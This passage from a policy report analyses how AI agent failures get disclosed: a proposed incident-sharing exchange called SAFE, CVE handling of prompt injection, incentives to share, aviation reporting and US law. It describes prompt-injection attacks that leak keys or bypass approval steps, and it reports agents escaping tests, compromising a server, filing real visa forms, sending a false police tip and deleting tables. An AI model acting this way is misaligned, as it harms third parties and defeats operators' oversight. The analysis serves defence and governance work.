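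If that report explained how to exploit the flaw, any reviewer could break the embargo, and some might work for the vendor's competitors. It would be safer to tell SAFE that the agent used an unpublished flaw, describe the agent's permissions and the monitor that missed the escape, and add the technical details after the patch. The public report on day 30 could also omit those details under the draft's exception for security constraints.

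A vulnerability report can also uncover an incident. A researcher might report a flaw in a harness, prompting the vendor's customers to search their logs. One customer might then find that an attacker had used the flaw months earlier. SAFE would want to hear about that attack even though the vendor had already patched the flaw.

### Why many agent failures fit disclosure badly

A vendor normally reproduces a flaw before repairing it, but an agent may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. OpenAI (2026) pays for reports of prompt injection only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Some threshold is reasonable because reviewers can't investigate every odd output, but this one excludes an attack that works in one run out of five. An attacker who tried that attack on ten users would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

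The harm also changes with the task. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers who had turned off the approval step in their coding agents, on machines with credentials that reached the company's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted temporary database tables that the developers meant to rebuild, so no production data was lost and the company recorded no incident. But nothing in the setup would have stopped an agent from deleting a table that mattered. A rule that detected deletions would miss the next problem if it took another form, such as an agent copying a password.

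The agents, credentials and databases in this incident all worked as documented. The danger came from combining them, so there was no vendor to notify. SAFE would probably not have required a report either, because the databases belonged to the developers' own company.

Other weaknesses affect too many products for vulnerability disclosure to handle easily. A CVE number is most useful when it identifies the product version users need to replace, but one planted instruction may work on models from several developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The finder has to contact each developer separately, and a shared embargo becomes harder to keep as more developers join.

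There may also be no patch to issue after an attack on a model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares such attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application that passed on the attacker's text. NVIDIA, one of SAFE's drafters, concludes that CVEs should go to applications and the frameworks that run models, because a CVE for a model would usually just restate that models in general are open to an attack. Its one possible exception is a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because users can identify and replace the specific poisoned file.

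Prompt injection is harder to repair than SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep commands and data apart. A prompt has no such boundary, so indirect prompt injection "remains open by construction", according to *ACaM* (2026), which presents a tool for finding weaknesses in agents. *ACaM* describes working attacks for ten serious findings in nine agents, all of which were reported to the maintainers. A maintainer can use such a report to remove a permission, even if the underlying weakness stays.

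The remaining difficulty is deciding who is responsible, because several companies may each control part of the cause, as in the accounting firm's leak. CVD has coordinators for disputes among vendors, but the deployer of an agent often has to design the fix, whereas deployers in CVD mainly install it.

### How the CVE program and vendors treat agent flaws

The CVE program has been working on an AI policy for nearly two years. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the program, in January 2025 a working group was still clarifying when an AI-related flaw should get a CVE number. By October, the group had given the board a draft playbook that covered prompt injection, and had noted that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. No final version seems to have appeared.

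The CVE Program has been working on a different problem, the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI finds. More than 700 people registered for a forum on it in July 2026, but the CVE Program (2026) recorded no clear consensus on how far to change its processes. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies may assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other people's products. They may not do this if the product's maker assigns its own numbers, and for most other makers they must wait 72 hours in case the maker gets a number elsewhere.

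Meanwhile, the organizations that assign CVEs have been deciding about agents case by case. The CVE program has a category for products that build prompts in a way that leaves the model unable to tell outside text from the developer's instructions. In mid-October 2026, GCVE's public database listed 19 CVEs in this category (*Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*). That is very few compared with the 70,135 CVEs that Jerry Gamblin of Cisco forecast for the whole year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The count of 19 probably leaves out some cases, because assigners can file a prompt injection under another category, such as code injection.

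The table compares flaws that received a CVE with others that vendors handled in some other way.

| Product | Weakness | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab | A logged-in user could plant text in an agent's instructions and cause commands to run under other users' names | CVE-2026-96893, with fixed versions |
| Amazon's Strands Agents Tools | A crafted prompt could skip the step in which a person approves code | CVE-2026-78379, rated 9.2 out of 10, with a fixed version |
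| MoviePilot, an open-source program | Text on a web page could lead the agent to run commands on its computer | CVE-2026-77931, with no fixed version listed |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, in 2025 | A flaw in the boundary that decides when a user must confirm an action | CVE-2025-55284, with a patch |
| Agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft that connect to GitHub | Planted text could make them give up access keys | Bounties, but no CVE or public advisory |
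| OpenAI's agents | Prompt injection that reliably leaks data or causes harm | A safety bounty, for issues that may not count as security vulnerabilities |

In several of the accepted cases, a safeguard failed. MoviePilot, for example, required confirmation before dangerous commands, but the model could supply the confirmation itself. A programmer can fix that flaw without making the model harder to fool. This fits NVIDIA's view that CVEs should apply to the software around the model.

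CVEs are not assigned consistently, though. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on a method for auditing agents, lists CVE-2026-10176 for an agent that follows an attacker's coding standard and so writes unsafe database code. This seems closer to ordinary model behavior than the theft of access keys, which got no CVE.

The researcher Aonan Guan and a team from Johns Hopkins University showed that they could steal keys through all three agents that connect to GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid $100, Microsoft-owned GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed sum. An article on ThreatCluster adds that Anthropic raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, which is hard to reconcile with the decision not to publish an advisory. The article also criticizes AI vendors more generally for dismissing flaws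 in their own systems as "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk".

The vendors have a point, since nobody knows how to eliminate prompt injection. But Guan told The Register that some users are "pinned to a vulnerable version" and may never learn that it is vulnerable. If newer versions are safer, an advisory would have given those users a reason to upgrade. Even if they aren't, the vendors could have used an advisory to tell users to remove the agent's access to keys.

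An outsider can sometimes get a CVE when a maker responds slowly or not at all. The security company VulnCheck assigned CVEs for MoviePilot and for Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents. Context7's flaw had been public since March 5, but its CVE appeared only on August 18. Under the new pilot, an AI company could not assign a CVE to a flaw in the products of a maker that assigns its own, even if the maker had declined to assign one.

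### Proposals to extend disclosure to AI

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a version of CVD called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A flaw would be any unexpected behavior outside what the model's designers had intended, whether or not it affected security. An adjudication process would decide whether a report was valid, so a vendor could not reject one simply by calling the behavior expected. Vendors' handling of prompt injection in 2026 suggests that they still make this decision themselves.

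In March 2025, a larger group of 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields took up the idea in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025). They warned that many researchers report a flaw to one AI company but not to others it affects, or don't report it at all. They proposed a standard AI Flaw Report, legal language that companies could adopt to protect good-faith researchers, rewards for reporting flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone concerned.

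The report form has made the most progress. Longpre and colleagues presented the reporting tool FLARE-AI in June 2026, after comparing 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and NVIDIA. The existing forms ranged from 7 fields to 53, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Users first indicate whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, then see only the questions that apply. They also indicate whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, and the tool directs those cases to the proper authorities instead.

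FLARE-AI also does part of the coordination center's job. A reporter can send one machine-readable report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, some of which have committed to receiving reports this way. But nobody has to answer, and no coordinator follows up. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports centrally. This protects reporters and gives attackers less to steal, but nobody could spot a pattern across reports using FLARE-AI alone. It was still an early demo in June, and Longpre and colleagues had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs.

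The other two proposals have had mixed results. Longpre and colleagues still called legal protection for researchers "essential" in 2026, which suggests that companies' voluntary promises had not been enough. Rewards have spread further. OpenAI's safety bounty, launched in March 2026, covers some of what the 2025 paper proposed, but it excludes jailbreaks except in occasional private programs. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 forum post, welcomes the programs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but calls them "too narrow in scope and ambition".

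Salomon and colleagues most directly address the problem of agents that can do harm even though no part is broken. They propose that a company open a lasting record, called an agentic posture vulnerability, whenever an agent on an expected task could cause a serious effect that goes beyond its job, lacks a required check or would leave too little evidence. For the three developers, the record would list the missing approvals and the database credentials together. It would stay open until someone had limited the access, added a check or formally accepted the risk. One fix would be to make access to live databases read-only by default. The company would have to test every affected agent before closing the record.

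This is a sensible way to keep track of a danger between incidents. But the three people proposing it work for a security company, Bluebear Security, and illustrate it with one anonymous case whose records they can't release. The proposal dates from August, and nobody appears to have adopted it yet. Each company would also keep its records internal, so other companies would not learn of its discoveries unless something like SAFE collected them.

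### What each process could take from the other

SAFE would collect information that CVD leaves out. A CVE record doesn't cover the employee who stopped a bad email or the alert that staff dismissed, and it can't show that five companies with different products made the same mistake. An exchange could learn all this from operators' records without first showing that a product was defective or reproducing the agent's misbehavior.

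However, SAFE has no equivalent of the outside finder who can publish if a company does nothing. The member would hold the evidence and initially decide whether an event was reportable, so a wrong decision might never be discovered. The closest substitute is the victim, which can publish only if it notices the break-in. Hugging Face did so, announcing its intrusion before anyone knew whose agents were responsible.

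SAFE would not have solved Guan's problem either. If the researchers attacked only their own accounts, no agent entered a third party's system without permission, so the vendors would have had no incident to report. SiliconANGLE describes the exchange as a channel for organizations to report incidents, and it is unclear whether an outsider could file a report about a member's agent. Independent researchers are already among the draft's intended members, so it could let them file reports and require the company to reply by a fixed date.

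SAFE could also act as a finder. If its reviewers traced the leaks at the travel agency and the dental clinic to vendor X's default, they would have found a vulnerability in a product. They should tell vendor X privately and set a date for publication. That date could be only days away if customers could change the setting themselves. If only vendor X could repair the harness, SAFE would need an embargo, like any other finder, and would have to be willing to publish if vendor X missed the deadline, even if vendor X was a member.

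## Why companies share findings or withhold them

SAFE would depend on companies to report their own failures. A company that reports takes on legal risk and extra work, and most of the benefit goes to other companies, which can fix the same weakness before it harms them.

### The cost of one report

Suppose SAFE has 120 members, and one of them is the travel agency whose mail agent sent out passport scans. The agency's lawyers estimate that a report to SAFE would add $500,000 to its expected legal costs, for example by raising its chance of losing a $10 million lawsuit by five percentage points. The report would save each of the other 119 members $10,000, because they could correct the same setting in their own agents. Together they would save $1.19 million, $690,000 more than the agency would lose. But the agency would get none of those savings, so it is better off not reporting.

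The group as a whole benefits from the report if it saves each of the other members more than about $4,200. The agency would lose $500,000 regardless of how much the others saved or how many members joined the alliance.

The agency should count only the legal risk that the report itself adds. If its customers will hear about the leak anyway, a confidential report to SAFE may add little risk. A near miss has no victim to sue, so reporting one carries less legal risk, but outsiders are also very unlikely to find out if the company hides it.

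### What could change the decision

If every member had one incident a year and reported it, each would lose $500,000 by reporting and save $1.19 million through the others' reports, so all would be better off than if nobody reported. But any one member could do better still by withholding its own report and using the others'. Reciprocity therefore helps only if members can respond when another member withholds a report.

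Alliances could make reporting a condition of membership, for example by withholding a year's findings from any member they catch hiding an incident. Members would then be better off reporting an incident than hiding it if the chance of getting caught were above 42%. Catching members that often would be hard, because a member that files no reports may simply have had no incidents.

The penalty also depends on how much SAFE keeps from nonmembers. If SAFE published enough to give everyone 80% of the findings' value, losing the rest would cost a member only $238,000, less than half the cost of a report. Publishing is still the better policy because it protects companies outside the alliance, but it leaves SAFE with less to withhold.

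Legal protection makes reporting less risky but doesn't itself give companies a reason to report. Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage reporting. Customers may leave a company that admits to a leak or trust it more for its candor, and they may punish it far more severely if they learn that it hid a leak.

| Change to the example | Reporting compared with silence, for the agency |
|---|---|
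| None | $500,000 worse |
| Silence always costs it a year of the others' findings | $690,000 better |
| The same rule, but 80% of the findings' value is public | $262,000 worse |
| Legal protection removes 90% of the added exposure | $50,000 worse |
| The same protection, and candor brings in $100,000 of business | $50,000 better |
| A 20% chance that a cover-up comes to light and costs $3 million | $100,000 better |

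### What economic models predict

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Each firm chooses its spending, x, to minimize the sum of its expected breach losses and that spending, P(x, θy) × L + x. P is the probability of a breach, L is the firm's loss from a breach, y is the other firm's spending, and θ is the share of its security knowledge that the other firm passes on, from 0 to 1.

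In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend $100,000 if they were alone. If both share half of what they know, each can spend about $67,000 and be just as safe, because it receives the equivalent of about $33,000 from the other.

Now suppose one firm stops sharing but still receives what the other shares. The other firm gets no help and goes back to spending $100,000. Half of that benefits the firm that stopped sharing, which can now cut its own spending to $50,000, saving another $17,000. The other firm has the same reason to stop, so both end up sharing nothing and spending $100,000 each. Gordon and colleagues proved that this is the only stable outcome when firms choose freely how much to share and nothing else rewards them for sharing.

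A firm in the model withholds findings because sharing them would lead its partner to spend less on security and have less to share in return. This result does not depend on legal risk. In an alliance of 120 companies, one member's report would hardly change the others' budgets, so this motive is probably weak and the fear of lawsuits probably matters more.

Sharing always lowered the firms' total costs in the model, but it didn't always make them safer. In one numerical example, a firm that received outside help cut its own spending so far that its probability of a breach rose from 0.185% to 0.194%. SAFE's members could similarly cut back on their own testing if they treated its findings as a substitute.

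The model also assumes that a breach at one firm brings no customers to the other. Gordon and colleagues note that a firm that profits from its rival's breaches has a further reason to withhold findings. They suggest charging each member for the losses that others suffer and paying it a fixed subsidy in return. This would make every firm care about the whole group's losses, but the exchange would need to know each member's potential losses and how its security spending affects its risk, which nobody can yet estimate well for AI agents.

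Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005) by including customers in their model. Two firms sell competing products and decide how much to share and invest before they set prices. Sharing is risky because the information may leak and drive customers away. But customers trust a firm more when they know its competitor shares information with it. Sharing therefore strengthens the competitor, which can then charge more, and this lets the firm that shared raise its own price too.

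Under these assumptions, firms share some, but never all, of their information. They share more if they are large or if customers can easily switch between their products, since firms under heavy price pressure gain the most from easing it. If sharing didn't raise the other firm's sales, neither firm would share anything.

SAFE's larger members compete for the same customers, so the conditions partly fit. But a company buying an agent can't see whether the vendor reports all its incidents, even though it can see whether the vendor belongs to SAFE. A vendor could therefore join, gain customers' trust and still withhold its worst cases.

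### How much members of existing exchanges share

The alliance expects companies to take part because security teams are already used to sharing threat data. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But he said this in August, before anyone had to file a report.

The closest precedents are the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), which the US government has encouraged industries to set up since 1998. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Many of those companies may not have belonged to an ISAC, so these figures don't measure how often members reported incidents.

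*Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013), which looks more directly at the financial industry's center, concludes that the failure to get members to share had "seriously undermined" the reason for founding it. The paper also argues that many such alliances have membership rules that encourage free riding, and proposes adding an insurance option to reward members who share. Both sources are old and the centers may have improved, but the sources give little support to the idea that a culture of sharing is enough.

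Trust in the exchange also matters. Gal-Or and Ghose recall that in 2003 the security company NGSS cut ties with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), claiming that the center had passed NGSS's vulnerability information to third parties. In another incident, a hacker intercepted documents from the center and published details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software.

SAFE reports would also contain more sensitive information than most threat data. A bank that shares an attacker's internet address reveals almost nothing about itself, but a SAFE report would describe the company's own agent, that agent's permissions and the people who failed to stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists fear of a drop in sales or stock price among the reasons attacked firms stay silent, and those fears are stronger when the firm caused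 the incident.

The best evidence for the alliance's view comes from the summer's disclosures. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its AI models without safe-harbor protection, although neither of the victims it had managed to contact had noticed anything. Theoretical models that predict no sharing are therefore too pessimistic. But Anthropic began its search after OpenAI's disclosure, when the industry was under scrutiny and a cover-up would have been unusually damaging. Companies may be less forthcoming about routine failures that nobody is asking about.

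### The aviation system that SAFE's drafters cite

The Linux Foundation presents NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as an example of what SAFE could achieve. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system grew out of a crash on December 1, 1974. A TWA crew approaching Dulles airport in Virginia misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else.

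The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, funds ASRS, but NASA has run it since it opened in April 1976. NASA can't punish pilots or airlines, and people can report to it without giving the FAA their names. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls ASRS the "gold standard" for a voluntary system run by a non-regulatory agency, and attributes much of the trust in it to its separation from the regulator.

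Anyone involved in aviation can file a report, and FAA guidance (2021) covers potential problems as well as actual ones. A NASA specialist reads each report and removes anything that could identify the reporter but keeps the details of what happened. The staff includes retired air traffic controllers and mechanics as well as active and retired pilots. They add the most useful reports, without names, to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards to organizations that can act on them.

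NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and now usually gets over 10,000 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. SAFE would get far fewer reports, but NASA's ratio of about 250 reports to one alert suggests that producing one useful warning may take a lot of reading.

Pilots also have a personal reason to report. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will waive the penalty on four conditions, which NASA lists:

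- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within 10 days of the event.

Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the FAA waives only the sanction and can still find a violation, so TinyFish is too generous in describing this as immunity from enforcement. NASA's promise of confidentiality doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

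Even so, the waiver gives pilots a reason to report. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude may face a penalty if someone else noticed, and can avoid it by filing a form. SAFE offers the travel agency no comparable incentive.

### Evidence that aviation reporting improves safety

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several safety measures, including training in how flight crews work together and the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity during critical phases of flight. These claims are plausible, but they come from NASA's own anniversary account, and aviation also became safer for many other reasons. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

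The reports can't supply that number. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify or validate them, and a rise in reports may mean only that more people are filing. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026), which covers similar voluntary reports in business aviation, concludes that such data can show where risk is concentrated but cannot yet measure how much it has changed. SAFE should expect the same limit. It could show that many agents share a weakness but not prove that its advice had made agents safer.

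ASRS is also a better model for reporting near misses to SAFE than for reporting break-ins. ASRS deals mainly with individuals who fear a penalty from one regulator, which can promise to waive it. A company that reports to SAFE may fear lawsuits from victims, and neither the alliance nor a regulator can waive the victims' claims. ASRS excludes accidents, whereas SAFE's four main reportable events all affect a third party.

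SAFE could copy aviation more closely by creating a separate channel for near misses. An independent body could run it and let engineers report directly, provided their employers agreed not to punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that reporting systems rarely combine learning with accountability because the two goals require opposite designs, so separate channels may be needed.

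### Lawsuits without a safe harbor

SAFE has no safe harbor, which is a legal promise that nobody will use a qualifying report against whoever made it. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. If the customers whose passports leaked sued the travel agency, they could demand the logs it had kept for SAFE.

SAFE's rule on preserving evidence would change less after a serious incident than after a near miss. US companies generally have to keep relevant records once they expect a lawsuit, but without the rule they could often lawfully delete records of a near miss on their normal schedule.

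Lawyers may worry more about sharing a report than sharing raw logs, because logs take effort to interpret, while a good report explains in plain language which safeguard failed and who could have fixed it. Giving a lawyer's confidential analysis to an outside exchange can also end the legal privilege that protects it. A cautious company would therefore send SAFE only a list of events, without the explanation that other members need.

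Members of an alliance could sign a contract promising not to use one another's reports in court. This would help a company that feared a lawsuit from a fellow member, but it would not bind customers, regulators or companies outside the alliance. Broader protection would need legislation.

A law could protect the report without protecting the company from liability for the incident. For example, it could bar plaintiffs from using a SAFE report as evidence but let them obtain the original logs and sue over the leak. That seems fairer than full immunity, because part of the agency's $500,000 is compensation for people whose passports leaked. Immunity would make them bear the loss so that other companies could learn from the leak.

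### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

US law already protects some sharing of security information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires courts to dismiss lawsuits against companies for sharing "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures" with one another or the federal government, as long as they do so for a cybersecurity purpose and follow the Act's rules. One rule requires them to remove personal information that they know has no direct connection to the threat. Cyber threat indicators describe such things as an attacker's method, a vulnerability, or the actual or potential harm from an incident. Defensive measures are techniques or tools for detecting or stopping a threat.

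Congress wrote these definitions before companies used AI agents as they do now. The definitions would probably cover some parts of a SAFE report better than others.

| Material | Would the Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|
| The attacker's address and hidden instruction | Yes |
| A harness setting that lets unchecked messages through | Probably, as a vulnerability |
| A full agent trace containing customers' letters | Only in part, after removing unrelated personal information |
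| A near miss in which an employee stopped an attacker's transfer | Probably, because the Act covers potential harm |
| A near miss in which an agent almost deleted its operator's files, with no attacker | Doubtful |
| An account of why staff let a risky test continue | Doubtful |
| A reusable test or detection rule | Probably, as a defensive measure |

If an agent breaks into another company without being told to, the Act probably protects a description of how it got in, because the Act's definition of a threat depends on unauthorized actions that could harm a system and doesn't require a human attacker. Protection is less certain when the useful lesson concerns management or an agent's behavior on its operator's own systems.

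Even full coverage under the Act would leave the travel agency with most of its legal risk, because customers could still sue over the leak. The Act would stop them from suing the agency for giving protected material to SAFE, but it would not keep the agency's original logs out of court.

The Act is also close to expiring. In September, Congress extended it to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On December 8, the House introduced another stopgap that would extend the Act again and fund the government through March 19 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

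Banks, utilities and other industries want a much longer extension, through 2035. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). The Trump administration has also asked for a multiyear renewal. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

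The protection has lapsed before. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak writes of "a handful" in two years. Material that companies share while the Act is in force stays protected after the Act expires. But a SAFE member whose four-day deadline fell during a lapse would have to report without protection or report late. Congress renews the law for a few months at a time, which makes it hard for lawyers to base a permanent reporting program on it.

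### Antitrust concerns

Antitrust law forbids competitors from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and the Congressional Research Service lists fear of breaking it among the reasons firms don't share. This fear is mostly exaggerated for ordinary security information. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 Act then explicitly exempted the sharing of indicators and defensive measures, but not price-fixing or boycotts.

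SAFE could still face antitrust claims if it went beyond sharing technical findings. If its reviewers included makers of rival harnesses and its members agreed to stop buying from one vendor, that vendor could call the agreement a boycott by its competitors. It would be safer for SAFE to publish the test that the harness failed and let each company decide what to buy. Members should also keep prices, customer lists and product plans out of their reports. Regulators have a further reason to watch such alliances, since firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model share security information partly because doing so lets them charge higher prices.

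### The effect of leading developers staying outside

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the SAFE alliance by late October. Their absence deprives SAFE of reports from companies whose models run inside many other companies' agents. It also weakens reciprocity, because a member that reports how an OpenAI model failed would help OpenAI, which would have no duty to report anything in return. If SAFE publishes its findings, the three companies can use them without joining.

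They may also set up a competing body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a standards organization by early 2027, without government oversight. That organization may not collect incident reports. But if 120 companies split evenly between two exchanges that didn't cooperate, each report in the earlier example would save the other members of its exchange $590,000, barely more than it cost its author, instead of $1.19 million. The exchanges could avoid most of this loss by using the same report format and passing their findings to each other.

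### Who inside a company may share

Even a company that wants to share findings has to decide which employees may share them. A pilot can report directly to NASA, but SAFE's reports would come from companies. An engineer who is unsure what they may tell an outside reviewer has good reason to say little. SAFE could require each member to name the people who may speak to its reviewers and to state in writing what they may disclose.

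## Government guidance and legal reporting duties

A company deciding whether to tell SAFE about an agent's failure may already have to report it to a government. US guidance on such incidents is voluntary, but several European and American laws set reporting deadlines, some as short as 24 hours. Legislators wrote most of these laws with human attackers in mind, so the laws suit some agent failures better than others.

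### The key practices of October 2026

On October 16, 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" (SI), which is now the US government's preferred term for AI, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Their definition of an SI agent also covers agents already in use.

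In May, CISA and the NSA issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* to advise ordinary businesses. The October document is mainly for organizations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision.

The practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. To prepare, a developer would restrict each agent's access, use computers that it discards after one run, and limit communication between agents to intended channels. It would also score the severity of possible incidents, run drills and give outsiders a way to report an agent's behavior. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

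The detection stage includes checking that the monitors work. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, Johnson reports. The response stage covers collecting evidence and shutting the activity down.

In the recovery stage, the developer verifies and strengthens containment before letting agents run again. This practice is the most relevant to the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding the compromised server. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to know the risks and take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

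### What counts as a control incident

The agencies use the term "control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's limits. The agent is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. A control incident need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. It can also include moving physical machinery or contacting outsiders without authorization.

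Anthropic disclosed a case of this kind in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

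When the NSA (2026) announced the guidance, it described control incidents differently from the guidance itself, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". That wording could include a prompt injection attack, which the guidance treats as instructed, and exclude an escape with no outside effects, which the guidance includes. Companies should use the guidance's definition, but the difference could confuse someone who reads only the announcement.

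SAFE's triggers depend on harm or intrusion affecting a third party, so they select different events.

| Event | Control incident? | Reportable under the SAFE draft? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over an internal server | Yes | Probably not, except perhaps as a near miss |
| A planted email makes the accounting firm's agent leak bank details | Not primarily, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
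| A model files visa applications on a live government website | Probably | Probably, as an escape from a test that affected a third party |
| An agent breaks into another company without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| The furniture maker's agent pays a thief after reading a false invoice | Not primarily | Probably not |

A developer that used both definitions would catch more cases than one that used either alone, though neither definition would cover the furniture maker's loss. The word "significant" also leaves room for disagreement. The agencies ask each organization to set its own severity scores, and they list a method for doing so as future work.

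### Coordinating with affected parties, government and the public

The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Another of Anthropic's cases shows why coordinating with affected parties is difficult. In July, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticized a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

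The preparation stage partly addresses this, because outsiders could complain through a developer's reporting channel. But to use it, the police would have had to know whose model had written the tip, and Hugging Face would have had to know whose agents were in its systems. A shared contact point would be more useful to them, because victims could describe an unknown agent and developers could check their own records.

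Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Parnes' company, Mitiga, sells incident investigation, but the objection has merit. Nearly all of the practices are for the agent's operator, and because they are voluntary, a victim cannot insist on any of them. One practice does address victims, but a victim that nobody notifies has to investigate without the agent's logs, which may be the only record of what the agent took.

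The document sets up channels for companies to tell NIST, the NSA and CISA about incidents and near misses. Earlier in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The day before the document came out, news broke that the task force had put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures. Hoefer notes that the task force is also interested in hacks and jailbreaks, which go beyond control incidents.

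A task force's demand is not binding in the way a statute is, but a developer that wants government contracts may treat it as binding. The two efforts could also give developers two federal channels for reporting the same event.

Public sharing is the practice closest to SAFE's purpose. Other laboratories can learn from Anthropic's account of the visa forms to check what their agents do when a practice website fails to load. Hoefer warns that prosecutors as well as plaintiffs could use such a candid report, a risk that voluntary guidance cannot remove.

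### CISA's 2025 playbook

The federal government already had a voluntary channel for reporting AI incidents. In January 2025, CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. About 150 specialists contributed, partly through two exercises that Microsoft and Scale AI hosted. The playbook explained how partners could share information about incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA might do with it.

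CISA promised regular updates, but there is no sign of a revised edition. The definition of an incident was still in use at a NIST workshop in May 2026, where Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, applied it to attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data. They put misuse and malfunction in a second category and proposed a new definition for it based on harm.

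The playbook's definition covers threats to an AI system, to other systems that it enables or creates, and to information stored on any of these. OpenAI's agents did not enable or create Hugging Face's production servers, so the intrusion fits the definition poorly. Raunak and Cihon's second category would cover it, but an escape that harmed nobody would fit neither that category nor the playbook's definition. The October practices were the first of these federal documents to give such escapes their own category.

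More than 400 people took part in the May workshop. In November, NIST listed an update to SP 800-61, its general incident response guide, as work still to do.

### Reporting duties with legal force

Six laws could apply to an agent incident in Europe or the United States. They differ in what triggers a report, and not all of them had taken effect by December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
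|---|---|---|---|---|
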